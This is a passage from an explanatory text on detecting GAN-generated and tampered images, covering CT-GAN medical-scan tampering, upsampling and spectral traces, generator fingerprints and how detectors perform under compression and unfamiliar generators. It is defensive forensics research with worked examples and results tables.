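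The pasted growths had real texture, but it did not match the surrounding tissue. The grain changed abruptly, edges did not line up, and some airways ended where the pasted piece began. CT-GAN's discriminator received each completed cube with its surroundings, so it could penalise these mismatches during training. A radiologist judging whether a growth belongs in a scan relies on much the same local evidence, because the rest of the scan is real.

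Zhao and colleagues' satellite images also benefit from real data, although CycleGAN generated every pixel. The street map supplied a real layout, so the generator mainly had to add roofs, trees and shadows. In both cases, real data provide the large-scale structure, which a discriminator that examines small areas cannot check well. The adversarial loss trains the generator on the local texture that viewers inspect most closely.

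### Detecting tampered scans

Because the edited region is small, a detector that processes a whole slice can easily miss it. Solaiyappan and Wen (2021), in *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection*, trained five deep networks on CT-GAN's images. The networks classified only 43% to 61% of whole slices correctly. After the researchers cropped the slices around the tumour sites, accuracy rose to between 63% and 71%. Adding shifted, flipped and rotated copies of the images raised it to between 95% and 99%. But the dataset had only 106 altered images before copying. Cropping also requires knowing where the edit is, which nobody would know if a tumour had been erased from the scan.

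Larger datasets followed. For *M3Dsynth* (2023), Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues made 8,577 altered lung scans with pix2pix, CycleGAN and a diffusion model. The scans easily fooled automated diagnostic tools, but detectors trained on the dataset could detect and locate the changes. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) covers six types of medical image and twelve generators, and its detector outperformed human experts. *CTForensics* (2026) contains 75,990 CT images and covers ten generators.

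Researchers disagree about how well such detectors cope with unfamiliar generators. Zingarini and colleagues reported good results even when the training and test data did not match. Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *HexMIL*, consider existing detectors brittle in this situation. Their system divides each slice into patches and learns how much weight to give each patch, then each slice. Training scans only need to be labelled as real or altered, without marking the altered region. The weights show which parts of a scan most influenced the result. On generators absent from its training data, HexMIL's AUC was 9.1 percentage points higher than that of the earlier detectors. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random altered scan as more suspicious than a random real one.

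*MedForge* (2026) reports accuracy above 89% on four datasets from unfamiliar generators, where earlier detectors did much worse. Two of the four contained only fakes, so the researchers added real chest X-rays from another collection. A detector could do well on those two partly by recognising which collection an X-ray came from, instead of detecting the tampering.

Removed tumours remain especially difficult to detect. Pontorno and colleagues note that one method, Back-in-Time Diffusion, detects added tumours well but struggles with removed ones because the replacement closely resembles healthy tissue. Techniques that look for a camera's characteristic noise do not transfer directly to scans, because a CT scanner computes its images from many X-ray measurements, which changes the noise. Mirsky and colleagues tried one such technique on their altered scans, and it failed without modification.

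Mirsky and colleagues therefore recommended that scanners attach a digital signature to every scan. Hospital software could then detect any later change without judging whether the tissue looks real. The standard file format for medical scans already supported signatures in 2019, but the researchers had not seen a hospital imaging system that used them.

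## The traces that upsampling leaves

Fine detail was usually the best evidence that a satellite image was fake. In many generated pictures, much of that evidence comes from upsampling, the steps in which the generator enlarges a small internal grid to the size of the finished picture. Each step fills in pixels that the smaller grid did not contain, and the common methods do this in a regular pattern that repeats across the picture.

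### A picture as a sum of waves

Any row of pixels equals a sum of waves. Slow waves, which rise and fall only a few times across the picture, produce broad areas of light and dark. Fast waves produce edges, hair and grain. The spectrum lists how strong each wave is.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so the slow waves are much stronger than the fast ones. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) cites several studies in which the power (the square of the strength) falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency, so a wave twice as fast has about a quarter of the power.

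For a row of N pixels x(0), x(1), …, x(N − 1), the discrete Fourier transform calculates the spectrum as

X(k) = Σₙ x(n) e^(−2πikn/N).

The magnitude of X(k) is the strength of the wave that completes k cycles across the row. With two pixels, the formula gives just their sum and their difference, so the row (3, 1) has the spectrum (4, 2). With four pixels a, b, c and d, it gives

X(0) = a + b + c + d

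X(1) = (a − c) − i(b − d)

X(2) = a − b + c − d

X(3) = (a − c) + i(b − d).

X(0) measures overall brightness. X(2) measures the fastest possible wave, which alternates between light and dark at every pixel. X(1) and X(3) both describe the wave that repeats every four pixels, and their magnitudes are always equal.

### Why enlarging a grid copies its spectrum

The simplest way to double the length of a row is to insert a zero after each value. Nearest-neighbour enlargement repeats each value instead, and bilinear enlargement inserts the average of the two neighbours. The table applies all three to the row (3, 1). In the bilinear case, the row wraps around, so the last value is the average of 1 and 3.

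| Method | Pixels | Magnitudes in the spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Original row | 3, 1 | 4, 2 |
| Zeros inserted | 3, 0, 1, 0 | 4, 2, 4, 2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 3, 3, 1, 1 | 8, 2.83, 0, 2.83 |
| Bilinear | 3, 2, 1, 2 | 8, 2, 0, 2 |

With zeros inserted, the spectrum is the original one written twice. Zhang and colleagues proved that this happens with a row of any length. Let x′ be the enlarged row of 2N values. Its odd positions are zero and drop out of the sum, which leaves

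X′(k) = Σₙ x(n) e^(−2πik(2n)/2N) = Σₙ x(n) e^(−2πikn/N).

For k below N, this sum is X(k). For the upper half of the spectrum, k is k′ + N, which multiplies each term by e^(−2πin). That factor is always 1, so X′(k′ + N) = X(k′). In an image, the spectrum repeats both horizontally and vertically, so doubling the width and height produces four copies of the small grid's spectrum.

Nearest-neighbour enlargement is equivalent to inserting zeros and then adding each value to the one after it. The addition acts as a smoothing filter, which weakens the copy without eliminating it. In the table, it removes the fastest wave completely but only reduces the four-pixel wave from half of the overall brightness to about a third. The remainder is clearer in a longer row. Repeating each value of the coarse wave (1, 0, −1, 0) gives the staircase (1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0), which contains a faster wave that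 was not in the original and has 41% of the slow wave's strength.

CycleGAN's generator enlarges its grid with transposed convolutions, which amount to inserting zeros and then applying a filter with learned weights. The filter has to suppress fast waves to remove the copies, but Zhang and colleagues point out that training isn't guaranteed to produce such a filter. A filter that suppresses fast waves too strongly blurs the picture.

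CycleGAN doubles the width and height of its grid twice. If an area of the small grid has the value 1 everywhere, two rounds of inserting zeros turn a row of it into 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. The learned filters fill in the gaps, but any unevenness they leave repeats every four pixels. Zhang and colleagues draw the spectrum with the lowest frequencies in the middle, so a four-pixel pattern appears as bright spots at one quarter and three quarters of the width and height. They found such spots in the spectrum of a generated face but not in that of the real photograph it came from.

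### Checkerboard patterns

The same unevenness can also appear in the picture as a faint checkerboard. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) attributes it to the way a transposed convolution spreads each value of the small grid over a square of the larger one. If the squares are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, neighbouring squares overlap at every second pixel. With all inputs and weights equal to 1, the output along one dimension is 1, 2, 1, 2. In two dimensions these factors multiply, so some pixels receive four times as much as others.

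A filter width that is a multiple of the step, such as four pixels with a step of two, makes the overlap even. The checkerboards are then fainter but often remain, because the learned weights can still produce different values at alternate pixels. They are most visible in strong colours. A layer can easily output the average colour everywhere, but a bright red depends more heavily on the uneven part of the calculation.

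Odena and colleagues found the checkerboards in the output of untrained generators with random weights, so adversarial training cannot be their only cause. When they replaced every transposed convolution with nearest-neighbour enlargement followed by an ordinary convolution, the visible patterns disappeared.

The discriminator can also contribute to these patterns. Backpropagation through a convolution that moves two pixels at a time is a transposed convolution, so some pixels of the fake receive a much larger gradient than their neighbours. In one of the researchers' tests, a discriminator caused strong two-pixel patterns when its first layer moved two pixels at a time, but very mild ones when it moved one. The first layer of pix2pix's PatchGAN also moves two pixels at a time.

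### Finding CycleGAN's fakes from their spectra

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a classifier could use these traces across 14 categories of CycleGAN pictures, including horses, winter landscapes and imitation Monets. They trained it on one category at a time, giving it either the pixels or the spectrum of each colour channel. The training set for horses contained real pictures and fake ones that CycleGAN had made from pictures of zebras.

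They also trained classifiers without any CycleGAN fakes, using the imitation fakes described earlier. A system called AutoGAN makes these images, which look almost the same as the original photographs but contain the traces of upsampling.

| Training images | Input | Average accuracy, 14 categories | Accuracy on aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horses, real and CycleGAN | Pixels | 81.2% | 55.9% |
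| Horses, real and CycleGAN | Spectrum | 92.9% | 50.0% |
| Horses, real and AutoGAN | Pixels | 65.3% | 57.7% |
| Horses, real and AutoGAN | Spectrum | 94.0% | 63.5% |
| Varied photographs, real and AutoGAN | Spectrum | 92.3% | 88.9% |

The pixel classifier scored 99.2% on horses, but much of what it had learned did not apply to other subjects. The spectrum classifier could rely on traces that CycleGAN leaves regardless of the subject. Using spectra also made AutoGAN's imitations useful for training, because their upsampling traces are similar to those in CycleGAN's fakes. The two kinds of image differ in visual quality, and that difference misled the pixel classifier.

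The aerial photographs, which come from the dataset of street maps and satellite pictures, were an exception. Buildings look small and regular from that height, and Zhang and colleagues found a tilted pattern in the spectra that no other category had. A classifier trained on these photographs classified new ones with 100% accuracy, so the fakes contained usable traces. The classifier trained on horse pictures had trouble with them because it had not seen such unusual spectra. Training on 4,000 varied photographs largely solved the problem.

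Images of apples, oranges and building fronts caused problems only when used for training. The real photographs in these categories had been heavily compressed, which removes most of the high frequencies. A spectrum classifier trained on apples averaged 57.1% accuracy across the categories, and one trained on oranges averaged 52.7%. The apple classifier mostly erred by classifying fakes as real, so it scored only 8.4% on the Cézanne pictures, most of which were fake. A classifier trained on horses, however, distinguished real from fake apples with 99.4% accuracy.

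The traces also depend on the upsampling method. When the researchers rebuilt CycleGAN with nearest-neighbour upsampling, a spectrum classifier trained on the original version scored 54.0%, close to chance. Training on fakes from both versions raised the score to 96.5%. Such differences also affect a classifier's accuracy on generators it was not trained on.

### Smoother enlargement in StyleGAN

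Frank and colleagues averaged the spectra of 10,000 StyleGAN faces and found a grid of bright points that was absent from the average spectrum of 10,000 real faces. They trained a linear classifier, which only multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, to distinguish real faces from fake ones. It was 75.8% accurate when given the pixels of images 1,024 pixels wide, and made no errors on 10,000 test images when given the spectra.

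To test whether upsampling caused the grid, they retrained StyleGAN three times on 256-pixel-wide photographs of bedrooms, changing only the upsampling method. The first method repeated each value. The second, StyleGAN's standard method, also smoothed the result with the filter (1, 2, 1), which halves the strength of a wave that repeats every four pixels. The third used the binomial filter (1, 4, 6, 4, 1), which reduces that wave to a quarter of its strength.

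| Enlargement | Linear classifier, pixels | Linear classifier, spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 74.8% | 98.2% |
| Bilinear | 62.1% | 86.0% |
| Binomial | 52.6% | 84.2% |

More smoothing made the fakes harder to identify, as expected if the traces come from upsampling. But switching from the bilinear to the binomial filter lowered the accuracy of identification from spectra by less than two percentage points, even though the average spectrum looked cleaner. When Frank and colleagues examined which frequencies the classifier relied on, they again found a grid. A small convolutional network still identified the pictures from all three versions with 100% accuracy. The researchers concluded that the problem was structural, because a GAN has to turn a short list of numbers into a large picture.

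In *Watch your Up-Convolution*, Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) described a picture's spectrum more simply, as a single curve showing the combined power of waves in all directions at each frequency. They then trained small autoencoders to restore photographs shrunk to half size. Transposed convolutions added far too much high-frequency power, while nearest-neighbour and bilinear interpolation left too little, and a detector can use either error.

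After training on only 16 labelled faces, their detector made no errors on the test images from two collections. The result on one collection is weak evidence, because its real and fake faces came from different sources and the detector may have recognised how each source processed its files. In the other, the researchers had trained the GANs on the same celebrity portraits that served as real examples. On face-swapped video, where the cropped faces were only about 80 pixels wide, accuracy fell to 85% for single frames and 90% when the detector combined its results for the frames of a video by vote. The swapped faces had too little high-frequency power, and Durall and colleagues suggest that the software either enlarged them by interpolation or blurred them afterwards.

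### The dispute over the cause

*Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (2019) reported that spectral power keeps falling at the highest frequencies in real photographs but stays roughly constant in generated pictures, and it treated this as a shortcoming that deep image-generating networks share. It proposed a detector that fits a curve to the highest-frequency part of the spectrum and compares the curve's shape with known examples.

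Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021), in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, disputed that the discrepancy is inherent to convolutional generators. They reasoned that the earlier layers could not be directly responsible, because their grids are too small to hold the highest frequencies. They therefore changed the last upsampling step and kept the losses and the rest of the networks the same. Across three GANs trained on faces, every version that inserted zeros had the discrepancy, and 22 of the 24 versions that used interpolation avoided it. Image quality, measured by FID, stayed comparable.

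They also tested the curve-fitting detector, which they had trained on fakes from the unmodified generators. The table shows the share of fakes the detector caught for one of the three GANs and for StarGAN, the face editor.

| Last enlargement | Wasserstein GAN | StarGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros inserted | 99.8% | 64.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.1% | 52.1% |
| Bilinear | 0.2% | 0% |

StarGAN still showed the discrepancy with nearest-neighbour enlargement and lost it only with bilinear enlargement. Chandrasegaran and colleagues did not claim that changing the last layer always works, but one counterexample is enough to show that a convolutional generator need not have this flaw.

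Their result is compatible with Frank and colleagues' because the two groups measured different things. Chandrasegaran and colleagues judged by eye whether a curve of power at each frequency, averaged over all directions, fell as it does for real photographs. This averaging can hide a grid of narrow peaks, and such a grid still exposed StyleGAN's pictures after heavy smoothing. So a generator can have the right amount of high-frequency power overall but distribute it in an unnatural pattern.

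Researchers also disagree about why training does not correct the error, since the layers after each enlargement can learn to filter it out. In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) trained a generator without a discriminator to reproduce ten pictures. When they added a loss that compared spectra, the generator learned to compensate for the artifacts of inserted zeros. Durall and colleagues had found that a single layer of 3-by-3 filters could not do this, but a whole generator has more filters. Upsampling therefore makes the error likely, but whether it remains depends partly on the training signal.

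Schwarz and colleagues then tested discriminators and found that they could guide a generator to correct high frequencies if those frequencies were strong. In photographs they are weak, so an error there changes the pixels very little and the discriminator gives poor guidance. The 2020 paper *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* reached a different conclusion from an experiment that swapped pictures' low and high frequencies by reversing the sign of every second pixel in a checkerboard pattern. GANs trained on the altered pictures did much worse, even though the high frequencies were now the strong ones, so weak high frequencies cannot be the whole explanation. The generator's bias may account for some of the drop, since Schwarz and colleagues found that interpolation makes high frequencies harder to produce even when they are strong.

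Durall and colleagues, and Jung and Keuper in *Spectral Distribution Aware Image Generation* (2020), showed that developers can reduce these traces by changing how they design and train a generator. But in 2021, Schwarz and colleagues found that none of the remedies they examined removed the discrepancies completely.

Newer generators, including diffusion models, still leave regular peaks in the spectrum. Many diffusion models use a decoder that upsamples. In *Beyond Spectral Peaks*, Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) examined uncompressed pictures from eight recent generators and found peaks in all of them, typically from patterns that repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels. A detector that measured only the peaks caught about three quarters of the fakes when set to wrongly flag 5% of real photographs.

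They then erased the peaks and retested five neural-network detectors that had worked well on the original pictures. Only one depended heavily on the peaks, losing about half of its detections on average. The others lost between none and about a quarter. Most of these detectors must therefore also use other evidence, which the experiment does not identify. *EviDet* (2026) still uses traces of resampling, but measures them at several scales because detectors that look for one fixed pattern do worse when generators change their upsampling.

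### Fingerprints of individual generators

Frequency-based detectors mostly rely on discrepancies that vary from one generator to another, according to *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026). Relying on them is a weakness when the generator is unknown, but they can help an investigator identify which generator made a picture.

Investigators have long matched photographs to cameras in a similar way. Small manufacturing flaws in a camera's sensor leave the same faint pattern in every photograph it takes. Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, applied the method to GANs. They first ran a noise-removal filter f on each generated picture X to estimate its visible content, then subtracted the result from the picture:

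R = X − f(X).

The remainder, or residual, consists of the fingerprint F, which is the same in every picture from that generator, and noise that varies from picture to picture. Averaging many residuals reduces the noise and leaves F. With 512 pictures, independent noise shrinks by a factor of √512, or about 23. The averages settled into nearly regular patterns that differed from one GAN to another.

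To test a new picture, Marra and colleagues calculated its residual and correlated that residual with each fingerprint. The correlation is close to 0 if the two patterns are unrelated and rises towards 1 as they become more alike. The researchers began with two generators: a CycleGAN that turned oranges into apples, and ProGAN, StyleGAN's predecessor, trained on pictures of kitchens.

They reported the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of correct matches accepted against the share of wrong ones accepted as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a random correct match scores higher than a random wrong one. For example, if two correct matches score 0.30 and 0.10 and two wrong ones score 0.20 and 0, the correct match scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

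The AUC was 0.990 for CycleGAN pictures and 0.998 for ProGAN pictures. These figures measure how well the fingerprints separated two generators, not how well the method tells fakes from photographs.

A harder test had 22 possible sources: nine CycleGANs, six ProGANs, five StarGAN edits and two Nikon cameras. Assigning each picture to the closest fingerprint identified the correct source 90.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for random guessing. Saving the generated pictures as high-quality JPEGs lowered the accuracy only to 90.1%. Most of the errors involved two StarGAN edits, "male" and "smiling". All the StarGAN edits come from one generator with the same weights, so their fingerprints are likely to be similar.

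Generators of the same design also had weakly related fingerprints even when trained on different pictures, so the layers seem to determine part of the pattern and the learned weights the rest. Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018) found in *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* that changing only the random starting weights gave a GAN a distinct fingerprint. GAN training does not settle on the same weights each time, so two copies of a generator can make equally good pictures with different faint patterns.

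Yu and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise the sources instead of averaging residuals. Frank and colleagues later compared the two approaches on real photographs and pictures from four GANs. The averaging method identified the source of 64.3% of bedroom pictures and 80.1% of faces, while the network identified 98.3% and 99.7%. The network needs far more training pictures, and both approaches need examples from each generator they are meant to identify.

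Attribution now works with more sources. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan, 2026) reports 98.9% accuracy on one test with 25 classes and 95.0% on another with 27. Its network relies on faint local patterns specific to each generator, much as the earlier methods did. *SPRINT* (2025) notes that publicly known fingerprinting methods can be vulnerable to removal and forgery, so a match is not conclusive. Even a genuine match identifies only the generator, which thousands of people may have downloaded.

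### Colour cues from normalization

McCloskey and Albright (2018), in *Detecting GAN-generated Imagery using Color Cues*, looked for traces left by two other parts of ProGAN. One is normalization, which divides each pixel's feature-map values by the square root of their mean square. If a pixel has the values 3 and 4 in two feature maps, the divisor is √12.5, or 3.54, and the results are 0.85 and 1.13. Multiplying both values by ten, to 30 and 40, gives the same results.

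A bright sky or a lamp often exceeds what a camera's sensor can record, leaving an area of pure white in the photo. McCloskey and Albright expected GAN pictures to contain fewer overexposed pixels, even when the background is white. They measured the share of pixels at or above four brightness levels, from 240 to the maximum of 255, and trained a simple classifier on those four numbers.

It achieved an AUC of 0.70 on fully generated pictures. On photographs in which only some faces were generated, the AUC was 0.61, because the measurement covered the whole picture and most of the pixels came from a camera. Adding the share of very dark pixels lowered the AUC on fully generated pictures to 0.67. The researchers suggest that dark pixels may be less informative because the network's activation functions treat positive and negative values differently.

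The other cue comes from how ProGAN produces colour. Its last layer combines 16 feature maps into red, green and blue using learned weights, which can be negative and overlap heavily between the three colours. A camera's colour filters overlap less and cannot have negative sensitivity. McCloskey and Albright therefore expected unusual relationships between the colour channels, but a classifier that tested for them scored only 0.56 on fully generated pictures and 0.54 on the photographs with generated faces, barely better than guessing. They had adapted the classifier from one that detects artificially blurred backgrounds, and they suspect that retouched photographs among the real examples made it less accurate.

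## How well detectors work, and what makes them fail

Detectors can be almost perfectly accurate on pictures from a generator their developers have studied. But an investigator rarely knows which generator made a suspicious picture, and a website may have compressed and resized the file. Both problems lower accuracy, and flaws in the test collections can hide the drop.

### Detectors trained on CycleGAN's pictures

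Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of GAN-generated fake images over social networks*, tested existing forgery detectors on 36,302 pictures, half of them from CycleGAN. They trained each detector on all but one category of picture, such as horses and zebras, and tested it on the one left out. The best detectors, which included both deep networks and older methods that rely on features designed by people, were about 95% accurate. After compression similar to Twitter's, only the deep networks remained accurate, at up to 89%.

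Nataraj, Mohammed and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting GAN generated Fake Images using Co-occurrence Matrices*, used the same pictures but gave their network co-occurrence matrices instead of pixels. For each colour channel, a co-occurrence matrix counts how often a pixel with value i lies next to one with value j. For example, a row of pixels with values 10, 10, 12 adds one to the cell for (10, 10) and one to the cell for (10, 12). The matrix has 256 rows and 256 columns whatever the size of the picture, and it discards most information about what the picture shows.

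This detector was 99.7% accurate on new CycleGAN pictures from categories it had trained on, and averaged 97.8% on other categories. It did worst on building fronts (80.6%) and street scenes (92.0%). Nataraj and colleagues suspected this was because the original photographs in those two categories were JPEG-compressed.

They then compressed the test pictures. JPEG quality runs up to 100, and lower numbers discard more detail.

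| JPEG quality of the test pictures | Trained on original pictures | Trained on compressed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 74.5% | 93.8% |
| 85 | 69.5% | 91.6% |
| 75 | 64.5% | 87.3% |

Even light compression reduced the original detector's accuracy by a quarter. Retraining recovered most of the loss, so the compressed pictures still contained usable evidence.

After training only on CycleGAN, the detector was 99.5% accurate on StarGAN's pictures, but 90% of those test pictures were fake, so labelling everything fake would have scored 90%. When trained on StarGAN, the detector was 93.4% accurate on CycleGAN's pictures. This lower figure is better evidence that the detector can transfer between generators, because only half of the CycleGAN test pictures were fake.

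CycleGAN's own discriminator is a much weaker detector than purpose-built ones, which often exceed 99% accuracy on the kind of data they were trained on. Goebel, Mohammed and colleagues (2020), in *Detection, Attribution and Localization of GAN Generated Images*, trained CycleGAN on maps and aerial photographs and found that the discriminator was 80.4% accurate over the last 50 passes through the data. The discriminator has to keep up with a changing generator.

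Goebel and colleagues also tested how accuracy changes when a detector is given less of a picture. On pictures from five GANs, some of them compressed, accuracy fell from 89.2% with patches 256 pixels wide to 78.1% with patches 64 pixels wide. Small edits are therefore harder to detect and locate than entirely generated pictures.

### One detector for eleven generators

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, tested whether a detector trained on images from one generator could recognise images from others. They used 20 copies of ProGAN, each trained on a different kind of object, such as cats, buses or sofas. For each kind, they collected 18,000 generated images and 18,000 of ProGAN's real training photographs, or 720,000 images in all. They used these to train a ResNet-50 classifier already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet.

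The test covered 11 generators. Six were GANs: ProGAN itself, StyleGAN, BigGAN, CycleGAN, StarGAN and GauGAN. Two others turned label maps into street scenes without a discriminator, one brightened dark photographs, and one enlarged small ones. The last was the original type of face-swap software, tested on pictures from FaceForensics++.

Wang and colleagues reported average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks pictures from most to least suspicious. Suppose a detector ranks three fakes and three real photographs in the order fake, fake, real, fake, real, real. The precision at each fake is the share of pictures up to and including it that are fake, which is 1 for the first two fakes and 3/4 for the third. The average precision is the mean of these three values, about 91.7%. A perfect ranking gives 100%, and a random one gives about 50% if half of the pictures are fake.

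They compared several ways of training the detector. In some, the software randomly blurred the training pictures, compressed them as JPEGs, or did both. It treated real and fake pictures alike and did not alter the test pictures. The table gives the average precision for seven of the generators. The percentages in the last two columns are the chance that the software applied each change to a given picture.

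| Test pictures | No changes | Blur only | JPEG only | Blur and JPEG, 50% | Blur and JPEG, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 84.0 | 90.1 | 93.2 | 96.8 | 93.5 |
| StarGAN | 100 | 100 | 91.8 | 95.4 | 98.2 |
| GauGAN | 67.0 | 74.7 | 97.5 | 98.1 | 89.5 |
| BigGAN | 72.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 88.2 | 84.5 |
| StyleGAN | 96.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.6 |
| Enlarged photographs | 93.6 | 53.7 | 78.1 | 63.9 | 70.5 |
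| Face swaps | 98.2 | 95.1 | 88.1 | 66.3 | 89.0 |

Blurring and compressing the training pictures helped most with CycleGAN, GauGAN and BigGAN. A detector trained this way cannot depend entirely on ProGAN's finest details, so it has to use evidence that more generators share. For GauGAN, nearly all the gain came from JPEG compression. Randomly compressing both real and generated pictures also stops a detector from treating compression as a sign that a picture is real, which may partly explain the gain.

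The same treatment hurt detection of enlarged photographs, because these differ from real ones only in the fine detail that blur removes. The drop for face swaps, from 98.2 to 66.3, is harder to explain. An autoencoder generated these faces, and then the software resized them, blended them into real frames and compressed the video. Those steps disturb the patterns that a generator leaves, and Wang and colleagues found no obvious pattern in the average spectrum of the face swaps.

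Blending and compression cannot be the full explanation, because the detector trained on unaltered pictures ranked the same face swaps almost perfectly. Perhaps the processing left only faint evidence, which the other detector learned to ignore because blur and compression kept destroying it during training. The researchers could not identify a clear reason.

Variety in the training pictures mattered more than their number. The mean score over all 11 generators was 81.3 with two kinds of object, 87.8 with all 20 kinds but a tenth of the pictures, and 90.8 with the full set.

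Detectors trained on CycleGAN images transferred less well to other generators than those trained on ProGAN images. A detector that Zhang and colleagues had trained on the pixels of CycleGAN images scored 99.2 on StarGAN, whose generator has the same design as CycleGAN's, but 79.9 on GauGAN, 65.7 on StyleGAN and 55.1 on BigGAN, which is barely better than a random ranking.

### From a ranking to a decision

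A detector can have perfect average precision and still miss every fake. If it gives every real photograph a score of 0.1 and every fake 0.3, the ranking is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 labels every picture real. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy, using the detector from the last column of the previous table.

| Test pictures | Average precision | Accuracy at the original threshold | Accuracy at the best threshold |
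|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 93.5 | 85.2% | 86.3% |
| StarGAN | 98.2 | 91.7% | 92.8% |
| GauGAN | 89.5 | 78.9% | 85.5% |
| BigGAN | 84.5 | 70.2% | 81.1% |
| Face swaps | 89.0 | 53.5% | 80.7% |

The detector was good at ranking face swaps as more likely to be fake than real images, but its decisions about which images were fake were close to guessing. Finding the best threshold for those decisions requires labelled examples from the generator that made the fakes, which an investigator may not have.

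Wang and colleagues also collected 1,000 StyleGAN faces and 1,000 real ones from a website, all stored as JPEGs. The detector classified 83.6% of them correctly, and 74.9% after the researchers shrank the pictures from 1,024 pixels to 256. It did no better than chance on photographs of faces reshaped with Photoshop's Liquify tool, because Liquify moves existing pixels around and the detector can only find generated ones.

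They also pointed out that a forger usually needs only one picture to pass and can choose it from many. If a detector catches 90% of fakes and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts will pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

### The replication

Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, rewrote the detector from scratch. They confirmed that altering and varying the training pictures helps a detector recognise unfamiliar generators, but they scored 93.7 on face swaps, compared with the original 66.3.

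They traced this to a misreading of the method. The original software decided separately whether to blur a picture and whether to compress it, but theirs did both or neither. When they corrected this and trained the detector three times, it scored 72.4, 73.0 and 76.1 on face swaps. The loss on face swaps is therefore real, but its size depends on small details of training and partly on chance.

Frank and Holz also trained a detector only on pictures of cats and horses, with fakes from the newer StyleGAN2 instead of ProGAN. With blur and JPEG compression in training, its average precision on CycleGAN was 57.0, compared with 89.1 for a detector trained on ProGAN's cats and horses. They suggested that ProGAN may have more in common with the older generators in the test, and that developers might have to keep adding images from new generators to their training data.

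The choice of StyleGAN2 was probably not the only cause. In *Are GAN Generated Images Easy to Detect?* (Gragnaniello, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2021), a detector trained on images from 23 StyleGAN2 models was 96.5% accurate on CycleGAN's pictures. It had much more varied training data, stronger alterations during training and a different first layer.

### Compression and resizing

Most detectors shrink the picture in their first layer to save computation, which discards fine detail. Gragnaniello and colleagues removed this step from the ResNet-50 detector. They measured the share of fakes each version caught when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of real photographs.

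| Test pictures | Original design, trained on ProGAN | No early shrinking, trained on ProGAN | No early shrinking, trained on StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 80.5% | 81.5% | 99.5% |
| StarGAN | 89.4% | 97.6% | 100% |
| GauGAN | 86.3% | 93.5% | 97.1% |
| BigGAN | 45.2% | 92.0% | 99.4% |

These results are for uncompressed pictures at their original size. When the researchers compressed or resized the pictures, several of the seven published detectors they compared did much worse. Halving the width and height was especially damaging, because it averages away the pixel-level patterns that generators leave. Detectors trained on altered pictures were more stable. Gragnaniello and colleagues concluded that reliable tools for detecting GAN pictures were still very far off.

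Social networks routinely resize and compress uploaded pictures. *TrueFake* (2025), a collection of 600,000 real and generated images, includes copies shared on three networks so researchers can measure the effect directly.

Such processing affects some newer detectors much less. In *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026), a detector called SimLBR caught 90.0% of unprocessed fakes from three generators at a 5% false-alarm rate. It caught 87.3% to 91.8% after various kinds of resizing and JPEG compression, with the threshold reset for each. SimLBR analyses pictures with a large general-purpose vision network that other researchers had trained.

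### Frozen vision models and neighbouring pixels

UnivFD, which Ojha and colleagues introduced in 2023, popularised this approach. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, to turn each picture into a list of features. CLIP's weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only a linear classifier that uses these features to separate real pictures from fake ones. With so few adjustable weights, the detector is less able to specialise in one generator's patterns. Later systems such as FatFormer and C2P-CLIP adapt CLIP to the task, and SimLBR uses DINOv3, a network that learned from pictures without captions.

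NPR, a 2024 detector, instead looks for the effects of upsampling on neighbouring pixels. Nearest-neighbour enlargement, for example, produces identical neighbours. Later layers change their values but can leave a regular relationship between them. NPR's classifier uses these relationships, which occur whether the picture shows a face or a street.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, tested these detectors and their own, ACEF, on pictures from GANs and on several collections from the web, including Chameleon and WildRF (pictures from Facebook, Reddit and Twitter). The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on real pictures and its accuracy on fakes.

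| Detector | CycleGAN | StarGAN | GauGAN | Chameleon | WildRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 96.1% | 99.3% | 82.5% | 59.9% | 63.5% |
| UnivFD | 98.3% | 95.8% | 99.5% | 50.7% | 55.3% |
| C2P-CLIP | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 51.1% | 59.6% |
| AlignedForensics | 55.3% | 77.6% | 68.6% | 71.0% | 80.1% |
| ACEF, largest version | 97.7% | 89.1% | 98.9% | 93.5% | 95.9% |

C2P-CLIP makes almost no errors on the three image translators but is close to chance on Chameleon. Compression and resizing are only part of the reason, because pictures on the web also come from newer generators. Even on images that had not passed through a social network, C2P-CLIP's average fell from 92.7% on nine GANs to 65.7% on nine generators from the diffusion group. A high score on CycleGAN is therefore weak evidence that a detector will be accurate on a picture from an unknown source.

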